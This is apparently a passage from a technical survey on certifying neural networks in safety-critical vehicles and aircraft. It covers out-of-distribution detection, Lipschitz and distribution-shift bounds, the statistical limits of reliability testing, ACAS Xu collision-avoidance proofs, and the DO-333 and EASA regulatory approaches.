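A range check is useless for a camera image, because every pixel value lies between 0 and 255 in any weather. Engineers instead use an out-of-distribution detector, which scores each image and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. The score is meant to be high for images like the training data and low for unfamiliar ones. One simple score is the highest probability the network assigns to any class.

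Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. A detector that flags scores below 0.65 catches one unfamiliar image and raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.75 catches both unfamiliar images with no more false alarms, but raising it to 0.85 adds a second false alarm. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, called the AUC. Here five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83.

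A detector with a high AUC may still be unusable. Researchers often report results at a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images. In a car that processes 20 images a second, that threshold would cause one false alarm a second on average. If the fallback required three alarms in a row, and errors on successive images were independent, it would activate falsely about once every seven minutes. Successive images are very similar, though, so errors tend to cluster and the true rate would probably be higher.

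Designers also have to train the detector without knowing what unfamiliar images will look like. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) studies when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable over a set of situations if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the data grow. The algorithm must do this in every situation in the set, at a rate fixed in advance.

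Suppose a detector measures only the brightness of an image, and all familiar images have a brightness between 40 and 60. The designer can choose a rule that rejects every image above some limit or one that rejects every image below some limit. The first kind of rule can be perfect if all unfamiliar images are brighter than 60, and the second if they are all darker than 40. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which kind to choose, even with unlimited data.

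Allowing a rule with two limits solves this example, but the general problem remains. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, proves that detection isn't learnable over the set of all possible situations, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. Even without overlap, it is learnable with standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a greyscale image of just 8 × 16 pixels has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, so the result guarantees little for any realistic amount of data.

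The theory also shows that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. A detector for a runway camera might therefore learn to reject pictures of a car park. Fog is harder to detect because it thickens gradually and the training data may include some haze. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

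In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker definition that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. They also note that detectors work reasonably well in practice. But the weaker definition is less helpful for certification, because developers who don't know what the system will encounter can't tell when they have enough data.

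Even a perfect detector would check only that an image resembles the training data, whereas the proof covers only images in the verified domain. If a camera model defines that domain, as with the generators described earlier, an image could closely resemble the training data and still be one that the model can't produce.

### The time available for recovery

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. The fallback can help only if

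detection delay + switching time < time until recovery becomes impossible

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when a stationary lorry appears out of the mist 120 metres ahead, and the driving network misses it. On a dry road the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. It can continue at full speed for 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before a collision becomes unavoidable.

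Suppose the monitor receives ten images a second and needs five to raise an alarm, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The total delay is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 seconds, and the car stops 21 metres short of the lorry.

On a wet road, the same car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared and needs 112.5 metres to stop. This leaves 7.5 metres, which the car covers in a quarter of a second. The 0.8 seconds are therefore too long, and the car hits the lorry at about 11 metres per second.

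Bad weather can therefore make the detector's task harder and shorten the time it has. A faster monitor would help, but it would have to decide from fewer images and so would probably raise more false alarms. Slowing down in advance works better here, because at 27 metres per second the car would stop in time on the wet road with the same monitor. The fallback should begin by slowing the car as soon as the road is wet.

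An alarm can also come too early. Engineers working on Auto GCAS measured how much time was left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained. In the 2016 incident, the F-16 lost more than 900 feet of altitude per second on average, or about 90 feet every tenth of a second.

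### Trusting the monitor and the fallback

Enforcing the domain shifts much of the burden of proof from the network to the components that guard it. Nagarajan and colleagues state that the monitor and the fallback need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a wrong output from the network could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the fallback have to meet the strictest requirements in aviation.

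A range check of a few lines can plausibly meet such requirements, but an out-of-distribution detector for camera images is usually a learned function itself, as hard to specify as the network it guards. Commercial aviation allows a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a network made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the detector missed one in a hundred of these errors, an undetected error would occur once in a million hours, which is a thousand times too often. This figure assumes that the detector works at least as well on images the network gets wrong as on other images, which is doubtful if both learned from the same data.

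The harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback it triggers. If a lift door reopens when nobody is in the way, the passengers lose a few seconds. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them without its protection. The designers accordingly ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

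The fallback also has a domain in which it is safe. An aeroplane can't stop as a car often can, so its fallback has to keep it flying, perhaps in a circle. An artificial pancreas can stop delivering insulin to prevent low blood sugar, but this doesn't help a patient whose blood sugar is already too high. A DLR study of cargo drones proposed ending the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, which is acceptable only if the aircraft comes down where nobody lives.

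A fallback may also depend on the same wrong input as the network. If the sensors give the wrong position for an intruder, a Safety Net will use stored entries for the wrong encounter, just as the network will compute its output for the wrong encounter. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation system could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. In an F-16, the pilot can normally still fly the aircraft, but an unmanned aircraft would need a second fallback that doesn't use the failed sensor.

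## The view that guarantees can be extended by margins and probabilities

A range check accepts an intruder at 1,799 feet and rejects one at 1,801, although the network probably gives the two almost identical scores. Some researchers therefore think a guarantee should weaken gradually outside the verified domain instead of stopping at its edge. They limit either how fast the network's output can change or how often the system meets inputs the proof doesn't cover.

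### How far a margin reaches

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′| for all x and x′

The network in the worked example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), is flat for negative x, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and falls with slope −1 after that. Its smallest Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. The proof covered inputs from 0 to 1 and required the output never to be negative. At the upper edge, f(1) = 1, which leaves a margin of 1. For any x above 1,

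f(x) ≥ f(1) − L(x − 1) = 1 − (x − 1) = 2 − x

This is at least zero up to x = 2, so the property holds on an interval twice as long as the original. The interval can't extend further, because f is negative beyond 2.

Past that point, the formula still limits how far the output can violate the property. At x = 2.5, for example, the output is no lower than −0.5. If the output is a physical quantity such as a thrust setting, an engineer can judge whether half a unit matters. An engineer can't judge an advisory this way, because advising a left turn instead of a right turn is not a small error.

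The method can also miss a safe extension. At the lower edge, f(0) = 0, so the margin is zero and the formula gives no guarantee for negative x, even though f is zero there and the property holds.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, use this idea when developers must enlarge a verified domain to cover new driving data. In their example, a network has two inputs between 1 and 2, its output is proved to lie between 1 and 8, and any output from −10 to 10 is safe. The output can rise by 2 before it becomes unsafe. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, the proof extends to every input within 2/100 = 0.02 of the original domain. On a one-tenth-scale car, reusing parts of an old proof in this and related ways cut verification time to as little as 0.16% of the original.

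A bridge that carries twice its expected load will probably carry slightly more than the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that such arguments from a safety margin need continuity, which software normally lacks. A Lipschitz constant partly restores the argument for a neural network's scores.

The final decision can still jump when two scores swap places. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to calculate a distance within which this cannot happen. If input changes and score changes are both ordinary straight-line distances, the decision is stable within

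(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With scores of 7 and 5 and L = 1, this radius is 2/√2, or about 1.4. Like a local robustness proof, this guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that it is correct. Distance is harder to define for ACAS Xu because it has to combine feet with radians. Someone must decide how many feet count as much as one radian, and the shape of the guaranteed region depends on that choice.

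### Why the bounds become loose

Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. The easiest substitute is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them. In the worked example, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, x − 1). A change of 1 in x changes both numbers by 1, so the pair moves a distance of √2. The output layer, with weights 1 and −2, can stretch a change by a factor of up to √5. The product is √10 (about 3.16), more than three times the true constant. With this value, the margin at x = 1 extends the guarantee only to about x = 1.32, instead of x = 2.

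The product of the layer constants is too large because it assumes that every layer receives a change in exactly the direction it amplifies most, and the error multiplies with depth. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that for ResNet50, a common image network with 50 layers, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude above a lower bound taken from the steepest slopes at sampled images. Overestimating by a factor of about six per layer would produce this gap. Dividing a margin by a number that large gives a guarantee that covers only changes too small for a camera to register.

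Khromov and Singh give good evidence that the lower bound is close to the real sensitivity on realistic images. But the bound can't support a proof, because the network could be more sensitive at an image nobody sampled. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because their attention layers multiply inputs by each other.

There has been progress on smaller networks and limited regions. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes proved constants for a chosen region, in time that grows linearly with the number of layers. For very small regions, the result is close to the exact slope. However, a constant proved for one region is guaranteed only there, so an engineer who wants to use it to extend a proof by 0.02 must first prove it over a region that includes the extra 0.02. The result is a larger verified domain with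 its own edge, and people who take the strict view would say the logic has not changed.

Developers can also build the limit into the network. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and Brau and colleagues describe many ways to construct such layers. Computing the stability radius then takes a single run of the network, which is fast enough to do for each input during operation. Training becomes harder, because the restricted network must still separate the right answer from the others by a wide margin.

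### Changes in the whole mix of inputs

Operators often worry more about a change in the mix of inputs, such as faster traffic or more rain, than about one strange input. If the mix is known exactly, a verifier can compute how often a property holds. Suppose x in the worked example is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4. The proof for 0 to 1 shows that the property holds at least 25% of the time. A second proof that it fails everywhere from 3 to 4 shows that it holds at most 75% of the time. Checking more intervals narrows the range towards the true value, 50%. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of calculation by finding and refining safe and unsafe regions.

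In practice the mix changes, and researchers need to measure by how much. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose half the cars on a road used to travel at 20 metres per second and half at 30, and now a quarter travel at 20 and three quarters at 30. A quarter of the probability has to move by 10 metres per second, so the distance is 2.5 metres per second.

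Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, use this distance to limit the network's risk, meaning its average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. If the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs is at most ρ, they state that

new risk ≤ old risk + ρ · L

Here L, which limits how fast the loss can change with the input, is the network's Lipschitz constant multiplied by a constant for the loss. With an old risk of 0.01, a shift of 2.5 metres per second and L = 0.002, the new risk is at most 0.015. A loose Lipschitz constant can make this guarantee useless too. In this example, if L is 0.4 or more, the bound exceeds 1, and the loss can never be higher than 1 anyway.

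The bound depends on four stated assumptions:

- The relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, a condition called covariate shift.
- The distance ρ is a design limit or a valid estimate from data. With one input, engineers can compute it by sorting two samples, but with many inputs they need far more data.
- The loss changes gradually with the network's output, which rules out simply counting wrong answers.
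- Somebody has proved an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Gokavarapu and colleagues show by example that a small shift can be harmful. A network outputs 0 for every input, and 0 is always correct, so its risk is 0. The inputs then move by a tiny amount and the correct answer becomes 1 everywhere, so the risk jumps to 1. This happens because the first assumption fails, not because of uncontrolled sensitivity, as they present it, since a constant network has no sensitivity. The miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 had a similar effect.

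The bound also needs a condition that the list leaves out. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop, and a network always predicts that the car can stop in time. Obstacles used to appear at 41 metres in 99% of cases and at 39 metres in 1%, so the network was wrong 1% of the time. Now they always appear at 39 metres, and the network is always wrong. The distributions are only 1.98 metres apart, the relation between distance and stopping hasn't changed, and the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. The formula therefore limits the new risk to 1%, although the actual risk is 100%.

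The proof wrongly compares the loss at two nearby inputs as if each possible answer had the same probability of being correct at both. To repair the bound, engineers have to assume that these probabilities also change gradually, and add a term for how fast they change. Near a physical limit such as a stopping distance, that term can be very large.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) avoids the network's Lipschitz constant by using the Hellinger distance, which compares how probable events are before and after the change. Its bound needs only the average and variance of the loss before the change, and it stayed useful as networks grew, while bounds based on Lipschitz constants became loose. In the stopping example, the Hellinger distance is about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an engineer would know that the old error rate was irrelevant.

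Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with an interval. An engineer measures the network's errors on cases with known answers. If 90% of its distance estimates are within 8 metres of the truth, the engineer reports each new estimate as plus or minus 8 metres, and the interval contains the true distance about 90% of the time as long as conditions stay the same. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) proves guarantees for changed conditions. If every error grows by at most 1 metre, widening the interval to plus or minus 9 metres restores the 90%. If 5% of cases also come from completely different conditions, the wider interval may contain the true distance only 85% of the time.

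This is a good example of a guarantee that weakens gradually, but it is an average over all cases, so most of the misses could occur on the same foggy morning. Aviation is also concerned with failures millions of times rarer than one in ten.

### Splitting the risk into inside and outside

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, express a network's failure probability as a sum over all inputs, in which each input that produces a wrong answer counts as much as its probability of occurring. The same sum can be divided into cases inside and outside the reach of a proof:

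P(harm) = P(harm and inside) + P(harm and outside)

If the proof excludes harm inside, the first term is zero. The second cannot be larger than the probability of being outside, so

P(harm) ≤ P(outside)

"Inside" must mean that every premise of the proof holds, so a false sensor reading counts as outside even if it passes the range check. The proof must also be about harm, which usually means a closed-loop property, and the domain must cover nearly all of normal operation. Property φ3 of ACAS Xu meets neither of these last two conditions, so here it would give a bound close to 1.

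Engineers then have to show that the system is rarely outside. Suppose exits occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). If λ were large enough to make this probability only 5%, an exit-free run would be a surprise, so engineers reject rates that high or higher. Solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

By the rule of three, after t hours without an exit from the verified domain, engineers can be 95% confident that the exit rate is below 3/t per hour. To show that exits happen less than once in ten million hours, they need about thirty million hours without one. One aircraft flying continuously would take more than 3,400 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take ten years. If one exit occurred, the total required would rise to about 47 million hours.

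Without any proof, engineers would need the same thirty million hours of testing to show directly that harm occurs less than once in ten million hours. The proof saves no test time by itself. It may make the task harder, because most exits are harmless, so they occur more often than accidents.

The split still has two practical advantages. Before the network controls anything, engineers can count exits on human-flown aircraft that carry the sensors. They can also reuse much of that record after retraining the network, if they prove the property again. A record of accident-free hours with the old network would be much weaker evidence about the new one. The exit record doesn't carry over perfectly, since a network that steers differently may take the aircraft into different situations.

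The second advantage comes from a more exact form of the bound:

P(harm) = P(outside) × P(harm, given outside)

If testers stage about 300 exits and all end safely, the rule of three limits the share of harmful exits to 1%, including those that a monitor misses. If exits also occur at most once in ten million hours, harm occurs at most once in a billion hours. This holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two estimates has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. This is a large gain from 300 tests, but it assumes that staged exits are as dangerous as real ones, and testers can't stage exits that nobody has imagined.

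### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made the general case against proving extreme reliability by testing. They used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million hours, the rate in the example above. For a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce the first failure, and ten thousand copies would take about 114 years.

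Butler and Finelli showed why it is dangerous to avoid such long tests by multiplying the small failure probabilities of several components. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. If common errors make them fail together once in ten million hours instead, a century of testing would probably not reveal these joint failures. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. The calculation with staged exits avoids this problem if testers measure harm after an exit directly, but not if they multiply separate failure rates for the monitor and the fallback.

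Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what a person with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failure. Their answer is that the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore 50%. For example, after thirty million hours without an exit, there is a 50% chance that the next thirty million will also pass without one. Anyone who wants much more confidence needs to get it from another source, such as a proof, and justify it.

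Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulated tests can now be very extensive. They thought the basic message was still valid, because the simulation or the program that judges its results may be wrong. In particular, a simulator can't measure how often real inputs leave the domain, because its designers choose what the simulated world contains.

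They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit for all systems, since a developer with enough money, time and copies of the system can support a stronger claim. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

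### Letting tests and field data carry the claim

Bensalem and colleagues would rely mainly on statistics. They argue that existing verification methods can't handle the size of modern networks, that many desired properties have no formal specification, and that failures are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect network. Unlike proofs, field data also test every premise at once, including unstated ones, because a car driven on a real road has real sensors, rounding errors and surroundings.

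This argument is strong when the failure rates in question are moderate, but it depends on good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. If the monitor intervenes and nothing bad happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention to judge whether it was necessary. The paper also shows that records which list failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

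Defenders of proofs reply that field data have a domain too. A fleet's record describes the roads, seasons and traffic the fleet encountered, in the proportions it encountered them. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software, whose reliability differs greatly between sites. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence from old conditions can raise confidence in a system's safety under new ones. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through the winter, and its assessors want to know whether it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. They start 80% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than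 winter. The method uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with these figures. After 200 failure-free scenarios in summer, the assessors can be 84.4% confident of their claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%.

In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, up to a limit that depends partly on the assessors' initial beliefs. The example also moves to easier conditions, with difficult scenarios falling from 14% to 9% of the total. A company that moved from summer to winter would have little reason to be 90% confident that the new conditions were no worse.

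A proof is less exposed to this problem. It still holds if summer traffic contains more difficult cases, as long as they stay inside the domain. But the exit rate can change with the season, so a bound on it measured over thirty million winter hours could be wrong within a week if summer haze takes the cameras outside the domain every afternoon.

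## Avionics: whether proved properties amount to safety, and what regulators ask

Researchers have analysed aircraft collision-avoidance networks both as isolated functions and in simulated flight, which makes them a good test of whether proved properties add up to safety. The results seem contradictory at first, because some groups proved that a network keeps two aircraft apart, while others found encounters in which a similar network lets them nearly collide. All of these networks are research prototypes that approximate early or simplified versions of the ACAS X tables, and none is certified.

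Regulators also have to decide who is responsible for a network's output once the aircraft has left the operational design domain (ODD). The American and European authorities describe that output differently, but both are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent near collisions. They made five assumptions, all of which favour the system. Three were mentioned earlier (an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, noise-free sensors and immediate obedience to advisories). The fourth is that the ownship also flies at constant speed and receives a new heading command only once a second. The fifth is that each advisory produces exactly its nominal turn rate, with "clear of conflict" meaning straight flight.

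A proof under these assumptions would not have been enough for certification, because real intruders turn and pilots hesitate. A failure under them is much more informative, because it means the system has a fault that would remain even with perfect sensors and perfect flying.

Bak and Tran worked backward from near collisions. They took every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and used the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states and discarded any state where the network would have given a different advisory from the one that leads to the near collision. They repeated this from the remaining states, one second at a time. If no states remain, that near collision can't happen. If the search gets back to a distance beyond 60,760 feet, where the system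 is not yet active, it has found a path from a harmless start to a near collision.

Nobody can run a network on infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran rounded the inputs before they reached the network. At first they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. States that round to the same values get the same advisory, so one run of the network covers them all. Four of the position squares created by rounding cover the circle of near collisions. With 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, the search had 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 starting sets.

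Bak and Tran's search usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute. When they replayed such paths on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

In one of these encounters, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still nearly collide. Bak and Tran suggest that the system should start alerting at a longer range. The alerting range may not be the whole problem, because the ownship seems to have time to get out of the way. Even at 100 feet per second, the lowest speed in the training range, a strong turn moves it about 560 feet sideways in 15 seconds, and the fastest intruder takes more than 45 seconds to arrive.

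In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder is behind the ownship, which is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −π to π. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is probably the cause.

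### What simulations missed

The networks' designers had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions, choosing speeds and angles at random from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches averaged about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches would have contained none.

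The simulations also understated the ownship speeds at which near collisions can occur. At equal altitude, no near collision in 150 million runs involved an ownship faster than about 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. For converging altitudes, the highest speeds were 343 in the simulations and 964 in the search.

Simulations can still estimate how often a failure occurs, which the search can't. At equal altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near collision. The simulations used randomly chosen speeds, so this isn't the rate for real traffic. In these cases the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, roughly a light aircraft meeting something faster than most airliners.

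A developer might exclude such encounters from the ODD. Bak and Tran tried this by requiring the ownship to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that no near collision was possible. But this range is close to the speed of sound, and few operators want an unmanned aircraft that must always fly that fast. The lower limit also leaves little margin, because the original system had a near collision at 964 feet per second, less than 4% below it.

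The proof covers only the version with rounding, and the original networks may behave differently between the rounded values. A manufacturer could avoid this by installing the rounding step in the aircraft. Bak and Tran think this might appeal to certifiers because the system would then behave like a large table. The analysis also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks, and the near-collision zone is only 1,000 feet across. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

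### Closed-loop proofs that succeeded

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) worked forwards from the start of an encounter. They divided the inputs of VerticalCAS, and of HorizontalCAS, a similar simplified system for turns, into small cells. For each cell, a verifier found every advisory the network can give. They assumed that the network might give any of these advisories anywhere in the cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set never contains a near collision, the system is safe for all future time.

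The method builds a closed-loop guarantee from many open-loop proofs. For HorizontalCAS, this required 14.8 billion verifier queries over 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. A property like φ3 can contribute to safety, but only when combined with a model of how the aircraft moves and enough other properties to cover every state the aircraft can reach.

Both systems passed under ideal conditions. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed those conditions to see when the proofs would fail. For VerticalCAS, they let the ownship's vertical acceleration differ from its nominal value. The table shows the smallest vertical separation they could guarantee at the moment horizontal separation is lost. A vertical separation below 100 feet at that moment counts as a near collision.

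| Permitted deviation in acceleration (ft/s²) | Guaranteed separation (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

This is useful to an operator, who can compare the steps in which the margin shrinks with measurements of how pilots respond. The method overestimates what the aircraft can do, so the failure at 6 doesn't show that they would nearly collide.

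HorizontalCAS had much less tolerance. With exact turn rates, the guaranteed separation was 1,046 feet, more than twice the required 500, but even slight uncertainty in the turn rates made the proof fail. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more often, after which the proof held for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but the model used to design the advisories had allowed the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second.

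If the pilot may respond up to three seconds late, the aircraft may still be climbing after the VerticalCAS network advises a descent, and the network can then reverse its advice repeatedly. A rule against a second reversal made the system provably safe. In HorizontalCAS, allowing position errors of up to 5% of the distance made the verifier about a hundred times slower, and the proof failed because the network might keep switching between advising strong left and strong right turns. Julian and Kochenderfer expected that a similar rule or a heavier penalty on reversals would fix this.

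These proofs are consistent with the near collisions Bak and Tran found in ACAS Xu, because those occur at speeds the proofs don't cover. HorizontalCAS fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. When Bak and Tran applied their own method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at those speeds, they proved the rounded version safe in about a minute.

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues also got a positive result with the original ACAS Xu networks. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, they define ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, each with a range of starting positions, and prove all ten safe. They designed the set to challenge verification tools and say it doesn't cover every possible encounter. The five networks they verified are among those that Bak and Tran showed can fail outside these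 encounters.

### Deriving the property from a safety proof

Engineers usually choose properties such as φ3 because they sound sensible. They can also work out which property safety requires and verify exactly that. For example, the discussion of run-time monitors used the rule that a car can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2ad. At a speed v of 20 metres per second and a braking rate a of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs a distance d of 40 metres.

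Suppose a network decides every tenth of a second whether to brake or keep the current speed. If the car keeps its speed until the next decision, it travels 2 metres. At 42 metres or more, it can therefore wait. Between 40 and 42 metres, it has to brake now. The required property is

if v²/(2a) ≤ d < v²/(2a) + 0.1v, then the network brakes

This is an open-loop property, but if it holds for every speed and distance in the stated set, each decision leaves the car able to stop, so the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

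*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general method. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving properties of programs that control physical systems whose motion follows differential equations. The method starts from a control envelope, a set of permitted actions for each state, that has already been proved safe. It converts the envelope into a property the network must satisfy, then checks whether the network satisfies it. The property often contains terms such as v², which standard verifiers don't accept, so the method approximates the curves with straight lines and checks exactly any regions where the approximation is inconclusive.

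Teuber and colleagues applied it to networks that advise climbs and descents, with an intruder in level flight. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and they checked eight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were not, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses this to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

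Even the two positive results have a large gap, because the analysis, like the earlier work that supplied the envelope, ignores "clear of conflict" advisories. A network that wrongly issued one would therefore pass, even though φ3 forbids that kind of mistake. Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples for both "safe" networks when the intruder climbs or descends.

VerticalCAS passed in 2019 and six of these networks failed, but the two studies examined different networks, under different assumptions about acceleration and with different criteria for passing. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the edge of the system's range, so a network could pass by avoiding difficult situations. Teuber and colleagues require good advice in every state from which the envelope guarantees an escape, including states that the network's own advice would never have led to. The stricter requirement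 matters if a sensor detects an intruder late, because the network then has to start in the middle of an encounter.

### What DO-333 asks about assumptions

A developer with such a proof must still show a regulator that it applies to the aircraft. Regulators grade avionics by the worst effect a failure could have. Design assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E (no safety effect). Higher levels require more evidence.

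Developers of ordinary avionics software follow the standard DO-178C, tracing the code to written requirements and measuring how much of it their tests have run. Neural networks fit this process badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Coverage is then no guide to how thorough the testing was, which is one reason proofs are attractive.

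DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. They must show that the method is sound and that the mathematical property correctly expresses the requirement. They must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, including those about the computer and the range of the data. They still have to run some tests on the actual computer.

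For φ3, the developer would mainly have to justify the assumptions about input ranges and onboard arithmetic. The assumptions in the closed-loop studies would be much harder to defend. Nobody can justify assuming that intruders always fly straight, so the developer would have to prove safety for turning intruders as well or restrict where the system may operate.

DO-333 covers software, so the safety assessment of the whole system has to address whether a sensor reading is true. DO-333 also governs evidence gathered before approval, so if an assumption fails in flight, the system's design has to provide the response, for example through a run-time monitor and a fallback.

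### EASA's approach

The European regulator, EASA, is writing general guidance before it approves many products. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). EASA doesn't regard the paper as definitive, but can refer to it in individual certification projects.

Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the way a system learns from data. The aim is adequate confidence that the system meets its requirements, performs well on new data and copes with disturbances. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several duties that bear directly on the premises of a proof:

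- The developer has to test the network on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and give numerical bounds on how well it generalises to new data.
- Robustness evidence has to cover small disturbances as well as adverse and abnormal conditions.
- If the developer converts the trained network into another form for the aircraft, the conversion must not degrade its behaviour.
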